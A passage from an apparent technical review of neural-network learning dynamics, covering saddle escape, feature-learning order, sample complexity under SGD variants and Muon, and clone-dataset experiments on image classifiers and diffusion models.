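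A weak spike can therefore win if a weight vector happens to start closer to it. Take p = 4, one weight vector, a spike of strength 2 with a starting overlap of 0.01 and a spike of strength 1 with an overlap of 0.02. The products are 2 × 0.0001 and 1 × 0.0004, so the vector turns to the weaker spike. For random starts with both overlaps positive, the chance that the stronger of two spikes wins is

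(2/π) arctan((λ₁/λ₂)^(1/(p−2))).

If one spike is twice as strong as the other, the chance that the stronger one is learned first is 70 per cent for p = 3 and 61 per cent for p = 4. These chances do not improve as d grows, because the initial overlaps with both spikes shrink at the same rate.

The theorem guarantees that the j-th weight vector finds the j-th strongest spike only if the strengths are widely separated. For p = 3 and a probability of 90 per cent, each spike must be about 145 times as strong as the next. This is probably far more than necessary, since the formula for one weight vector and two spikes gives a probability of 94 per cent for a ratio of only 10.

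For p = 2, the data are matrices and the overlaps grow exponentially, so a lucky start matters much less. In 10,000 dimensions, the spike of strength 2 typically starts at an overlap of 0.01. The spike of strength 1 would have to start at about 0.1, ten standard deviations above the mean, to grow as soon. Ben Arous, Gerbelot and Piccolo proved that SGD matches weight vectors and spikes in order of strength if the strengths are sufficiently separated. If the strengths are equal, SGD finds only the subspace that the spikes span, because a matrix with equal spikes is unchanged by any rotation within that subspace.

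### Nonlinear networks

For networks with activation functions, much of the evidence concerns the first saddle. Zhang and colleagues give the most general account of the later ones. They explain the sequence by sets of weights that training does not leave once it is in them. For example, two hidden neurons with identical weights receive identical gradients and stay identical, so together they act as one neuron. Near such a set, a wide network behaves like a narrower one. It approaches the narrower network's best solution, which is a saddle for the wide network, and then moves towards a set with one more effective unit. The extra unit raises the rank of the solution in a linear network, and is a kernel in a convolutional network or a head in an attention-based one. This explains why solutions become more complex, but which feature a new unit learns depends on the data and the initial weights.

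Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, studied how deep networks leave the saddle at zero weights. While the weights are very small, their direction changes quickly and their total length slowly, so they first settle into a direction along which they then grow. In the fastest of these escape directions, the deeper layers have nearly rank one. More precisely, the share of the squared singular values that lies outside the largest one is at most

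8cℓ^(−1/2)/(1 − cℓ^(−1/2))

in layer ℓ, where c depends on the data. The bound falls below 100 per cent only for layers beyond 81c², so even for c = 1 it is informative only in very deep networks.

The first layers can have higher rank than later ones. Bantzis and colleagues constructed a dataset for which the fastest escape has a first weight matrix of rank two, followed by matrices of rank one, whereas in a linear network every layer would have rank one. Their theorem describes the fastest escape direction but does not show that training follows it. They conjecture that later saddles increase the "bottleneck rank", the smallest number of dimensions through which the whole function can pass.

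How long the first plateau lasts is the subject of Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*. They study smooth activations such as tanh that are zero at zero and have a positive slope there. The first r layers start with weights of size ε and the others with weights of ordinary size. For gradient flow on a network with one output, they proved that the escape time is proportional to

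- 1/Γ, for r = 1
- log(1/ε)/Γ, for r = 2
- ε^(−(r−2))/Γ, for r ≥ 3.

Here Γ is the length of the vector E[yx], the average of the label times the input. These are the times for a linear chain of r layers with strength Γ. The total depth affects only the constants, because layers of ordinary size pass the signal on without weakening it.

The formula assumes that Γ is not zero, so it covers only targets with a linear part. Rawal and DeWeese tested it on images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, using both constructed targets and targets made from the class labels. They set the formula's constant from one MNIST measurement for each type of target, and for each r when they varied the number of small layers. The formula then closely predicted the other escape times, including those on CIFAR-10. The predictions also held when they replaced gradient flow with ordinary gradient descent or SGD.

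But their second theorem limits the rule that strong features come first. If the target is a sum of several nonlinear features and the network has one output, the network starts learning all the features together as it leaves the first saddle. Near zero weights, only the linear part of the target drives learning, and the linear parts of all the features add up to one vector. For example, if two perpendicular features have strengths 3 and 4 and the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance, the network grows along a mixture of the two. Its overlaps with them stay in the ratio 3 to 4, and Γ is proportional to the length of the summed vector, which is 5. Features can also cancel, which makes Γ small and the plateau long even if each feature is strong.

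This agrees with the linear theory. A network with one output has a correlation matrix with a single row, which has only one singular value, so several linear modes require several outputs. Rawal and DeWeese do not analyse how the network later tells the features apart, so their theorem does not show whether the network would then learn the stronger one first.

### How many steps add up to a smooth curve

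The loss of large models usually falls smoothly, roughly as a power of the training time or the amount of data. Such a curve can still consist of steps if there are enough of them. Let feature p have strength p⁻ᵝ, so that it contributes p⁻²ᵝ to the squared error, and suppose the network learns it suddenly at a time inversely proportional to its strength. In suitable units this time is pᵝ. By time t, the network has learned the first t^(1/β) features, and the error that remains is

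Σ q⁻²ᵝ over q > t^(1/β) ≈ t^(−(2β−1)/β)/(2β − 1).

This requires β > ½, since the total error would otherwise grow without limit as we add features. For β = 1, the error falls as 1/t:

| Features learned | Time | Error left | Share of the error removed by the latest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.645 | 61% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.395 | 39% |
| 10 | 10 | 0.095 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 100 | 0.010 | 1.0% |

The first steps are easy to see, but the later ones merge into a line on a plot with logarithmic axes. In a linear network, the curve is even smoother because the steps also overlap in time. A mode of strength 1/p takes about 2.2p units of time to rise, so the tenth mode takes about 22. But starting from a₀ = 0.001, the network learns half of the eleventh mode only about 1.8 units after it learns half of the tenth.

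The calculation assumes that the features do not interfere with each other. Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, proved that interference is negligible in one demanding case. Their target is

a₁σ(v₁·x) + … + a_Pσ(v_P·x),

with standard Gaussian inputs, perpendicular directions and positive strengths. The function σ is even and has an information exponent k of at least 4, so every feature alone would have a long plateau. The number of features P can grow as a small power of d. A network with m neurons learns the target by plain online SGD, without projection and with both layers training together.

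Each neuron has one weight vector, whose squared length is the neuron's output weight. This avoids the collapse that stops the denoiser with a cumulant spike, because the speed at which a weight vector turns doesn't depend on its length. Even extremely short weight vectors therefore reach their directions before they grow.

As with tensors, the next neuron and feature direction to align are the pair with the largest product of feature strength and the (k − 2)-th power of their starting overlap. But the network has many neurons, and the one with the largest starting overlap with a direction aligns with it first. This largest overlap varies much less from one direction to the next than a single random overlap does, so strength determines when the network learns each feature, up to logarithmic factors. Features of similar strength can still be learned out of order.

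Once a neuron has learned a feature, that feature disappears from the squared error and stops attracting other neurons. With a loss that only measures correlation with the labels, the feature would keep attracting them. Ren and colleagues point out that an earlier analysis with such a loss required the number of neurons to grow exponentially with the inverse of the smallest feature strength. In their own theorem, slightly more than P neurons are enough to learn P features.

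For strengths proportional to p⁻ᵝ with β > ½, they proved that the network learns feature p after about

pᵝ dᵏᐟ²⁻¹/η steps,

where η is the full step size. The squared error after t steps is then, up to constants and logarithms,

m^(1−2β) + (ηt/dᵏᐟ²⁻¹)^(−(2β−1)/β).

The first term is the error from features that the network has no neurons left to learn, and more training cannot reduce it. The second term is the power law from the simple calculation.

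If we choose the step size to suit the available data, the exponent changes. A weaker feature needs a smaller step as well as more steps, so the number of samples it requires grows as the inverse square of its strength, or p²ᵝ. For n samples, Ren and colleagues obtain an error of about

m^(1−2β) + (n/(dᵏ⁻¹ poly(P)))^(−(2β−1)/(2β)),

where poly(P) stands for an unspecified power of P. For β = 1, the second term falls as 1/√n, whereas the error within a single run falls as 1/t. The slower law is nonetheless the better result at any given n. Suppose the first feature costs one unit of data at its best step size. A step small enough for the hundredth feature finds the tenth after 10 × 100 = 1,000 units, but a step tuned for the tenth finds it after 10 × 10 = 100. The tuned runs start lower, and the long run catches up only at the end.

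Ren and colleagues also trained networks of different widths on 1,024 features with k = 4 and β = 0.8, in 2,048 dimensions. They used gradient descent on the average loss, so there was no sampling noise. The number of features was far larger for this dimension than the theorem allows. If we choose the best width and training time for a given amount of computation, the theory predicts that the error falls as the computation to the power −1/3. A thousand times as much computation, with about 46 times as many neurons, would then reduce the error by a factor of ten. The measured error fell slightly faster, which they attribute to the finite number of features.

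A power law in the loss does not prove that a network is discovering features one by one. Ren and colleagues note that SGD on linear models, whose features are fixed in advance, gives the same exponent for n samples. Telling the two cases apart requires looking at the individual features.

### Thresholds for individual features

In *Scaling Laws from Sequential Feature Recovery*, Wortsman Zurich, Tabanelli and colleagues (2026) determined how much data it takes to learn each feature when the features are complicated functions of the input. Each hidden feature hᵢ is a random polynomial of degree q in d Gaussian inputs. The target function sums the squares of these features with weights of size aᵢ, which fall as i^(−γ), and may pass the sum through a final function g.

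The whole target has degree 2q. A kernel method, which uses a fixed set of features, needs more than d²𐞥 samples to learn it. Wortsman Zurich and colleagues instead use a spectral method that works layer by layer. It treats all products of degree q as new inputs, of which there are about d𐞥, and forms a matrix from the labels and the pairwise products of these inputs. Each hidden feature appears in the matrix as a spike of size aᵢ, on top of noise of size about √(d𐞥/n). The spike stands out when it exceeds the noise, which gives the threshold

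n ≈ d𐞥/aᵢ².

They proved that the method finds a feature if n is much larger than this threshold and misses it if n is smaller by a factor of any fixed power of d. If q = 2, d = 100 and the strongest feature has strength 1, the method needs about 10,000 samples to find that feature and about a million to find one a tenth as strong.

Proving both halves was difficult because neighbouring features have similar strengths. Standard bounds on eigenvectors require the noise to be smaller than the gap between neighbouring spikes. For γ = 1, the tenth spike has size 0.1 but is only 0.009 larger than the next, so a proof based on the gap would require about 120 times as many samples as the threshold. The new proof shows that the number of samples needed depends on the size of the spike rather than the gap.

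Adding up the squared strengths of the missing features again gives a power law. For γ > ½, the error falls as

(n/d𐞥)^(−1+1/(2γ)).

Ren and colleagues found the same exponent for different targets and a different algorithm, SGD with a tuned step size. Wortsman Zurich and colleagues proved the exponent only for targets without the final function g, and conjectured it for the others. For γ < ½, the weak features together account for most of the error, so the error stays large until the method has found a sizeable share of them.

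In simulations, they checked individual features as well as the total error. With q = 2, γ = 0.4 and 400 input dimensions, the method found 20 hidden features in order of strength, near the predicted sample sizes. The transitions were gradual, as expected at a finite dimension. Because γ was below ½, the test supports the thresholds but not the power law. The results describe how much data the method needs, not how a network changes during training. Wortsman Zurich and colleagues cite earlier work connecting the method to gradient descent, but prove nothing about SGD themselves.

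When data are scarce, even the best possible method learns weak features last. Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal scaling laws in learning hierarchical multi-index models*, derived the best error rates that any method can reach for a large class of targets whose features decrease in strength. They also found a spectral method that attains these rates and recovers the features one after another. The exponent of Wortsman Zurich and colleagues matches these optimal rates, with d𐞥 in place of the input dimension. If there is plenty of data, a different training algorithm can change the order in which a network learns the features.

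## How other training algorithms change the order and the cost

Projected SGD needs about d² samples to learn the target h₃(v·x), although about d samples contain enough information to identify v. The data alone therefore cannot explain why projected SGD needs so many. We can separate the effects of the data and online SGD by keeping the data the same and changing the algorithm.

### What online SGD can learn from a label

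For one sample, the gradient of the squared loss ½(f(x) − y)² is

(f(x) − y)∇f(x).

In the gradient, the label y appears only once, multiplied by ∇f(x). Online SGD uses each sample only once, so ∇f(x) depends on the input and earlier samples but not on the current label y. The average gradient therefore gives information about the target only through averages of the form E[y h(x)], where h is a function of the input, and not through averages such as E[y² h(x)]. A correlational query is a request for an average of the form E[y h(x)], answered with a small error.

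This restriction sets a minimum cost. Two random candidates for the hidden direction have an overlap of about 1/√d, so for a target with information exponent k, their labels have a correlation of about d⁻ᵏᐟ². A single function h can't correlate strongly with many targets that are nearly uncorrelated with each other. Its typical correlation with one of them is at most about d⁻ᵏᐟ⁴. An average over n samples has an error of about 1/√n, so detecting the correlation requires

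n ≥ dᵏᐟ²,

unless the algorithm makes exponentially many queries. For k = 4 and d = 1,000, the typical correlation is 0.001 and the minimum is about a million samples. Online SGD needs about a billion.

This conversion from queries to samples is a rule of thumb, because SGD uses individual samples rather than averages. But it raises the question of whether a gradient method can get from dᵏ⁻¹ down to dᵏᐟ².

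### Smoothing the loss

Online SGD uses the loss only at the current weight vector, where it is almost flat. Damian, Nichani and colleagues (2023), in *Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD*, replaced the loss at w by its average over the points

(w + λz)/‖w + λz‖,

where z is a random unit vector perpendicular to w and λ sets how far away the points lie. The algorithm calculates this average separately for every sample, so it needs no extra data.

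For k = 4, the part of the loss that depends on the hidden direction is proportional to m⁴, where m is the overlap. At a nearby point, m becomes m + λ(z·v), apart from the rescaling. The average square of z·v is about 1/d, so the fourth power averages to

m⁴ + 6m²λ²/d + a constant.

The new middle term is only quadratic in m. With d = 10,000, m = 0.01 and λ = 10, it is 600 times as large as m⁴. The rescaling divides both terms by the same factor, about λ⁴, but the noise shrinks even more. The points around w overlap with each other by only about 1/λ², so much of the gradient noise cancels in the average. The benefit stops growing at λ = d^(1/4), because random directions in d dimensions already overlap by about 1/√d.

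Damian and colleagues proved that the search takes about

dᵏ⁻¹/λ²ᵏ⁻⁴

samples, up to logarithms. At λ = d^(1/4) this equals dᵏᐟ², the minimum for correlational queries. In simulations with k = 3, 4 and 5 and dimensions from 256 to 8,192, the number of samples grew with an exponent close to k/2. Smoothing narrows the gaps between features of different order, but a higher k still costs more.

Ordinary minibatch SGD might smooth the loss without being designed to. Its noise spreads the weights around a central point over short periods, so over longer periods training follows something like an averaged gradient. Damian and colleagues conjecture that a suitable learning rate and batch size could reach dᵏᐟ² this way.

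### Using each sample twice

Practitioners usually go through their data many times, and the argument about correlational queries fails as soon as a sample returns. Consider one neuron σ(w·x) and a first gradient step of size ρ/d on the correlation loss 1 − yσ(w·x). The step adds (ρ/d) y σ′(w·x) x to w. For another random input, this changes w·x by only about 1/√d. For the same input, the change is about ρ y σ′(w·x), because the squared length of x is about d. A second gradient on the same sample is therefore proportional to

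y σ′(w·x + ρ y σ′(w·x)) x.

The label now also appears inside σ′. Expanding this expression in powers of ρ gives terms in y, y², y³ and so on, so the second step trains on a transformed label.

The target h₃ shows how much this can change. Let z = v·x and y = z³ − 3z. The average of yz is zero, which is why online SGD has no linear signal. Squaring the label doesn't create one either, because y² is an even function of z. But cubing it does:

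E[y³z] = E[z¹⁰] − 9E[z⁸] + 27E[z⁶] − 27E[z⁴] = 945 − 945 + 405 − 81 = 324.

The cubed label has information exponent 1, so its push towards or away from v no longer contains the tiny factor m², and the number of samples needed falls from about d² to about d. For d = 1,000, ignoring constants, that is a thousand samples instead of a million.

Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, call the first step "hidden progress". After it, w has gained no overlap with v, but its response to each training input already depends on that input's label. They proved that, with suitable activation functions, two gradient steps on the same batch of order d samples weakly recover v for h₃ and many other targets. In simulations with d = 5,000 and batches of 15,000 samples, two steps on one batch gave a clear overlap for h₃, while training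 with a fresh batch at every step gave none despite using more data. The theorem also disproved a conjecture by Abbe and colleagues that reusing data could lower the number of samples needed only to about d^(leap/2).

Targets that are even in z, such as h₄, behave differently. Any function of the label y is then also even in z, so no transformation of y produces a linear signal. Dandi and colleagues proved that no fixed number of steps on a batch of order d finds v for such a target. But for h₄, y² has a second-order signal, since E[y²h₂(z)] = 192. This lowers the exponent from 4 to 2, and with an exponent of 2 the number of steps needed grows like log d.

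*Repetita Iuvant* (Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues, 2024) analyzes an algorithm that takes one new sample at a time and computes two gradients on it, the second at a temporary point determined by the first. The algorithm weakly recovers v after order d samples if the target is a non-even polynomial, and order d log² d if it is even. The guarantee for a single neuron holds for half of all random starts, and a few more neurons make success likely. The analysis uses the correlation loss and rescales w after every step, so the guarantees apply to a modified form of projected SGD.

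### The generative exponent

If algorithms can transform the labels, the information exponent no longer measures how hard a target is. Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues (2024), in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models*, replaced it with the generative exponent k*, the smallest k for which some function T satisfies

E[T(y)hₖ(z)] ≠ 0.

The generative exponent k* is never larger than the information exponent, since T(y) = y is an allowed transformation. The best transformation maps each label y to the average of hₖ*(z) over samples with that label. Even a target with no correlational signal can be easy. If y = zξ, where ξ is independent Gaussian noise, then y averages to zero for every input and the information exponent is infinite. But y² averages to z², so k* = 2.

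For k* above 2, Damian and colleagues proved that two broad classes of efficient algorithms need about d^(k*/2) samples, and they gave an algorithm that succeeds with that many. For k* = 1 or 2, order d is enough. The following costs leave out constants and logarithms:

| Target | Information exponent | Generative exponent | Online SGD | Smoothed SGD | Each sample used twice | Best efficient method |
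|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₃(z) | 3 | 1 | d² | d^(3/2) | d | d |
| h₄(z) | 4 | 2 | d³ | d² | d | d |
| z² exp(−z²) | 4 | 4 | d³ | d² | no saving proved | d² |

The function in the last row stays hard because z² − 1 averages to zero for every label, so no transformation of the label can produce a second-order signal. Each label between zero and the maximum is compatible with two values of z², one below 1 and one above, and their probabilities make the two deviations from 1 cancel. Damian and colleagues constructed smooth targets for every value of k*, so there is no limit to how hard a target can be.

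Transforming the labels doesn't help when they take only two values. If y is always +1 or −1, every function of y has the form a + by, so T(y) contains no more signal than y. The product of k coordinates on ±1 inputs therefore remains a k-th order problem even when training reuses samples. For Gaussian inputs, the same argument applies to sign(z₁z₂z₃), whereas z₁z₂z₃ itself becomes a second-order problem.

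Reusing samples flattens some staircases and creates others. On the target z₁ + h₃(z₂), online SGD finds z₁ after about d samples and z₂ after about d². The algorithm of Arnaboldi and colleagues finds both after about d. They also simulated training on

h₄(z₁) + sign(z₁z₂z₃).

The algorithm found z₁ from the first term after about d log d samples. That left a product of two unknown coordinates, which it found with about d log d more. Online SGD can't use the first term this way, because h₄ is harder for it to learn than the product of three coordinates. Learning in stages therefore still occurs under a different algorithm, but which targets have useful stages depends on the algorithm.

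### Many passes over a fixed dataset

Early theory on reusing samples studied special schedules, such as taking two steps in a row on the same sample. Fan and Wang (2026), in *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Multi-Index Models*, analysed standard SGD, which repeatedly draws random minibatches from a fixed dataset. They assumed that the number of samples is proportional to d and that the batches are much smaller than the dataset, and derived exact equations for training over a fixed number of passes as d grows.

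In these equations, a random jump occurs each time training selects a given sample. Replacing the jumps with continuous Gaussian noise, a common approximation, gives the wrong result except in special cases such as linear regression or a very small learning rate. SGD follows gradient flow on the training data when the learning rate is very small, but at larger rates it can end in local minima that generalise differently.

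Fan and Wang also studied the start of training when the ratio of samples to dimensions is large, and found that the generative exponent, not the information exponent, determines whether SGD can learn a target from order d samples. So the main conclusion about reuse also holds for SGD as people run it, although they leave its long-term behaviour open. Other parts of the theory still don't cover reuse. For instance, Demir and Doğan (2026) analyse networks whose width grows in proportion to d in *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks*, but only for a single pass over the data.

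### Data without labels

A denoiser has no labels to transform. For an isolated cumulant spike, efficient algorithms probably need about d² samples. Székely and Bardone found that, with unlimited computing time, about d samples are enough to tell spiked data from Gaussian noise. In small dimensions, an exhaustive search over candidate spikes began to succeed at about that number.

The d² threshold comes from the low-degree method, which measures how well the two kinds of data can be separated by polynomials of the whole dataset whose degree grows only slightly faster than log n. Under the hardness conjecture, no polynomial-time algorithm can do better than these polynomials. Whitening removes the spike from the covariance, so the first useful polynomials are of fourth order in each sample. Two random candidate spikes have an overlap of about 1/√d, and the fourth power of that is 1/d². The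 signal from n samples is therefore n/d², so the threshold is about d² samples. Without whitening, second-order polynomials would detect the spike, and the threshold would be about d.

Projected SGD needs d³ samples to learn a cumulant spike. If the conjecture holds, any efficient algorithm needs at least d² samples on this data. The remaining factor of d then comes from projected SGD itself, and reusing samples could remove at most that factor.

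Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025) tested several algorithms on this problem in *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*. They studied independent component analysis (ICA), which searches whitened data for the direction w along which the data look least Gaussian. It does this by maximizing or minimizing the average of G(w·x), where the contrast function G measures how non-Gaussian the projection is. The denoiser with one trainable direction has a loss of the same form, with ½σ(y)² + yσ(y) − σ′(y) in place of G(y).

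For data with a ±1 latent variable, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the costs are:

| Method | Samples | For d = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| FastICA, one step | d⁴ | 100 million |
| Projected online SGD | d³ | 1 million |
| Smoothed SGD, usual contrast functions | d³ | 1 million |
| Smoothed SGD, fourth-order contrast function | d² | 10,000 |

FastICA, the most popular ICA algorithm, is the slowest here. It replaces w by

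E[x G′(w·x)] − E[G″(w·x)] w

and rescales the result to length one. For Gaussian data the two terms cancel, so what remains comes from the spike and has a length of about m³, or d^(−3/2) at a random start. With infinite data, even this faint remainder is enough to find the spike in one step. With n samples, the noise in the averages has a length of about √(d/n), and it stays below the signal only if n exceeds d⁴. The theorem covers only the first step, but simulations with several steps agree with it. FastICA stayed at a random overlap with d² samples per step and recovered the spike reliably with d⁴. In between, at about d^3.2, progress was slow and erratic.

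Smoothing helps only with the right contrast function. The usual choices contain a second-order part, which gives no signal on whitened data but adds noise that smoothing doesn't reduce enough. The fourth Hermite polynomial has no such part. For the denoiser with a weak cubic activation σ = s·h₃, the function in the loss is nearly s·h₄, so smoothing should bring the number of samples needed close to d². But the term ½σ² adds a small second-order part, which would eventually cancel the benefit as d grows.

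FastICA needed fewer samples on real images than in the model. On patches from the photo collection ImageNet, it made no progress with 2d samples per training set but improved from the start with 2d². Ricci and colleagues ruled out third-order structure as the reason, because the contrast functions are symmetric and can't detect it. They think the non-Gaussian signal in images is strong enough to make up for FastICA's poor scaling. Their measurements of the signal's strength depended noticeably on the patch size, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

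They chose ICA because it finds edge-like filters in photographs, similar to those in the first layer of convolutional networks. In three such networks trained on ImageNet, the inputs' projections onto the first-layer filters became sharply less Gaussian between 1,000 and 10,000 training steps. They tracked the filters themselves only in AlexNet, where the edge filters formed during the same period.

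### Optimisers that remove the order

Smoothing and reuse mainly change how much data the network needs to learn a feature. Some optimisers also change which feature it learns first. Muon, which DeepSeek used to train its V4 language model, combines recent gradients into an update for each layer's weight matrix. It then adjusts the update so that all its non-zero singular values are approximately 1, which makes the weights move at about the same speed in strong and weak directions. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, studied a simplified version called spectral gradient descent, which uses only the current gradient and makes those singular values exactly 1.

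Take the earlier two-layer linear network with modes of strength 4 and 1, which learns the strong mode first under ordinary gradient descent. Under spectral gradient descent, each weight w in an unfinished mode grows at the constant rate

dw/dt = 1.

The learned amount is a = w², so both modes grow as t², and a mode of strength s is complete at time √s. The weak mode finishes first, at t = 1, when the network has learned a quarter of the strong mode. The strong mode finishes at t = 2. The loss falls from 8.5 to 4.5 and then to 0 without a plateau. The strong-to-weak order therefore comes from gradient descent, not from the data.

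The stronger feature can still finish first. In a simplified attention model, Dragutinović and colleagues proved that spectral gradient descent trains all attention heads at once, while ordinary gradient descent trains them one at a time. But the time to learn a direction is proportional to λ^(−1/3), where λ is the variance of the inputs along it. The stronger direction therefore finishes first, though eight times the variance only halves the time. Both theorems assume that each feature has its own direction in the weights at the start.

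Whether the lost order matters depends on the task. In one experiment, a convolutional network was trained to classify handwritten digits, with one extra pixel in each training image whose position revealed the answer. The network relied on the digit alone for much longer when trained with SGD than with Muon. When the pixel and the digit contradicted each other, the SGD-trained network ended up following the digit more often, while the Muon-trained network followed the pixel more often.

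Dragutinović and colleagues then varied the brightness of the pixel and measured the best accuracy that each network reached on images without it. SGD did better when the pixel was faint, and Muon did better when it was bright. A possible explanation, from the theory of linear networks, is that SGD concentrates on the strongest feature, which helps if that feature is the digit and hurts if it is the pixel, whereas Muon learns some of both in either case.

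Another experiment showed more clearly how losing the order can hurt generalization. A linear network had seven input sources and seven output destinations, all connected through one shared hidden layer. Every pair had the same task, mapping four symbols to four fixed vectors, but each source represented the symbols differently. Training covered only 14 of the 49 pairs. With SGD, the network also gave the right answers for the other 35. With spectral gradient descent, it fitted the training pairs just as well but failed on the rest. Learning one direction at a time had led SGD to a solution that all the pairs could share. That solution used about four dimensions of the hidden layer, as many as the task needs, while the spectral solution used many more.

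The same difference appeared in a small transformer trained to continue sequences that go round a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3. On steps of −2, the version trained with SGD did nearly as well as on steps of 2, but the version trained with Muon did poorly. Putting the training data in a planned order didn't help the Muon version, but controlling the order in which its weights learned did.

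These tasks are small, and Dragutinović and colleagues designed some of them so that a shared solution would generalise better. They note that nobody knows how to train large models stably with plain SGD, so the same comparison isn't yet possible at that scale. Their experiments all concern features of different strength or solutions of different complexity, and no one has tested whether Muon also changes the order in which networks learn covariance and then higher cumulants. Adam, which several of the denoising experiments used, hasn't been tested for this either.

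## Tests on image classifiers and image generators

Nobody knows the hidden directions of real photographs, so researchers cannot track a network's overlap with them as they can in the solvable models. They instead test the order of learning with clone datasets, synthetic data that copy only the low-order statistics of a real dataset. The most common clone consists of samples from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real images, so its cumulants above order two are zero.

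### What a clone can show

Suppose we train a network on real images and test it throughout training on both the real images and the clone. As long as the two losses are equal, the structure that the clone lacks does not affect the network's performance.

*An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics* (Wang and Pehlevan, 2025) uses the fact that a linear denoiser's squared error depends only on the mean and covariance of the data. A linear denoiser therefore has exactly the same loss on real images and on their clone. The best linear denoiser is optimal on the clone because the clone is Gaussian, but a nonlinear denoiser can do better on real images.

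A single ±1 pixel with added Gaussian noise of variance 1 illustrates this. Its clone is a standard Gaussian variable. The best linear denoiser halves the noisy value x and has a mean squared error of 0.50 on both. The best denoiser for the real pixel is tanh(x), which has an error of 0.45 on the pixel but 0.56 on the clone. As training moves from the linear solution to the nonlinear one, the loss falls on real data and rises on the clone. Only a denoiser that uses higher-order statistics can achieve an error below 0.50 on the real pixel.

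Equal losses don't show that the network has learned the covariance, since an untrained network has equal losses too. But if the network does better on the covariance clone than on a clone that copies only the mean, it is using the covariance.

The search for higher-order structure may also have begun while the losses are still equal, because a fourth-order signal barely lowers the loss until that search is almost over.

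### Classifiers trained on copies of CIFAR-10

Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023) carried out the first systematic test in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*. They used clones the other way round, training networks on clones and testing them on real images. If two networks start from the same weights, and the one trained on a clone does as well as the one trained on the real images, the extra structure in the real images has not yet helped.

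They began by training a single neuron to separate two classes of points, each filling a rectangle in the plane. The weight vector first turned towards m, the difference between the class means. It then turned towards C⁻¹m, where C is the covariance within the classes. This is Fisher's linear discriminant, the best choice for Gaussian classes with equal covariances. Finally, the fourth cumulant turned the weights towards the direction that separates the rectangles perfectly. The boundary between the classes was a straight line throughout, which shows that a neuron can use more and more statistics without computing a more complicated kind of function.

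The CIFAR-10 test used one Gaussian clone per class and two copies that were more realistic. One came from Wasserstein GANs, an older type of image generator, with a separate generator for each class. The other, cifar5m, came from a diffusion model. The table shows how long a ResNet18, a convolutional network with 18 layers, kept the same test accuracy on each copy as on the original images. Every training step used 128 images.

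| Training data | What the copy preserves | Accuracy matches for about | Images used by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian clone | mean and covariance of each class | 50 steps | 6,400 |
| Wasserstein GAN | also some higher-order structure | 1,000 steps | 128,000 |
| cifar5m | more realistic higher-order structure | 2,000 steps | 256,000 |

The same order appeared in a two-layer network, in the convolutional networks LeNet and DenseNet121, and in a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. According to Bardone and Goldt's summary of these experiments, the accuracy of the deep networks falls by up to 65 per cent when the higher-order statistics, which the networks learn later, are removed from the training images.

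Refinetti and colleagues ranked the copies in the lower two rows of the table by realism. They couldn't add the third, fourth and fifth cumulants one at a time, because a distribution with any non-zero cumulant above order two has infinitely many of them. Ranking by realism still took some care, because images from standard GANs looked convincing but had the wrong covariance and sometimes the wrong mean. The experiment supports the claim that networks use the mean and covariance first, but doesn't show whether they use third-order statistics before fourth-order ones.

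The comparison also hints that networks may not learn whole cumulants at a time. The third cumulants of the GAN images probably differ from those of real images. If accuracy depended on the full third cumulant, the GAN run should have diverged from the original run soon after the Gaussian run did. Instead, it stayed close to the original for about 20 times as many steps as the Gaussian run. Refinetti and colleagues suggest that only part of each cumulant matters at that stage. This fits the spike models, where all the higher-order structure lies along a single direction.

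When the test was repeated with a ResNet18 that had already learned to classify ImageNet photos, the network learned faster but in the same order. The repeat checked whether random initial weights could be responsible for the order, since a random sum of many pixels is often nearly Gaussian. The pretrained network's weights were instead large and strongly correlated.

They also asked whether training on the original images diverges from training on the Gaussian clone because the network finds subgroups within a class, such as cats and dogs among the animals. They merged the ten classes into two and trained LeNet on clones with either two or ten Gaussians. Both runs diverged from the run on the original images at the same point, so finer Gaussian groups did not account for the difference.

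The results on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, are weaker. The two-layer network and LeNet again matched their Gaussian clones at first, but the deeper networks diverged from theirs very early. This may be because the clone is inaccurate. With only 500 training images per class, a covariance matrix for the 1,024 pixels of one colour channel has a rank of at most 499, so more than half of its directions have no variance.

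### Swapping phases between textures

Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, found a test that needs no fitted distribution. A Fourier transform splits an image into waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). In images whose statistics are the same everywhere, such as textures, the amplitudes determine the covariance, and the phases carry only higher-order information.

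Another test used a two-layer network trained to distinguish cotton from lace in patches of 16 × 16 pixels. The network was then tested on patches that combined the amplitudes of one class with the phases of the other. After an initial search period, it did about as well on these mixed patches as on ordinary ones, so it was relying on amplitudes. Later, it did worse on the mixed patches because it had begun to use the phases. This method and the clone method have different weaknesses, so their agreement makes it less likely that either result comes from badly made test data.

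### A diffusion model on CIFAR-10 and CelebA

Bardone and colleagues applied the clone test to image generation. They trained a U-Net, a convolutional network common in diffusion models, to denoise greyscale CIFAR-10 images at 1,000 noise levels. They used the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 100 images. During training, they measured the loss on real images and on two clones, one with the same mean as the real images and one with the same mean and covariance.

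All three losses were equal at first. Then the loss on the mean clone stopped falling, while the losses on the covariance clone and the real images kept falling together. After about 1,000 steps, the loss on the real images dropped below the loss on the covariance clone. The order was the same in a test at a single noise level.

They repeated the experiment with 100,000 photographs of faces from the CelebA collection, reduced to 80 × 80 pixels in greyscale, and a learning rate of 0.0001. The network again used the mean first, then the covariance, then higher-order structure. The curves were noisier, probably because of the step size.

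### Is it the order or the strength?

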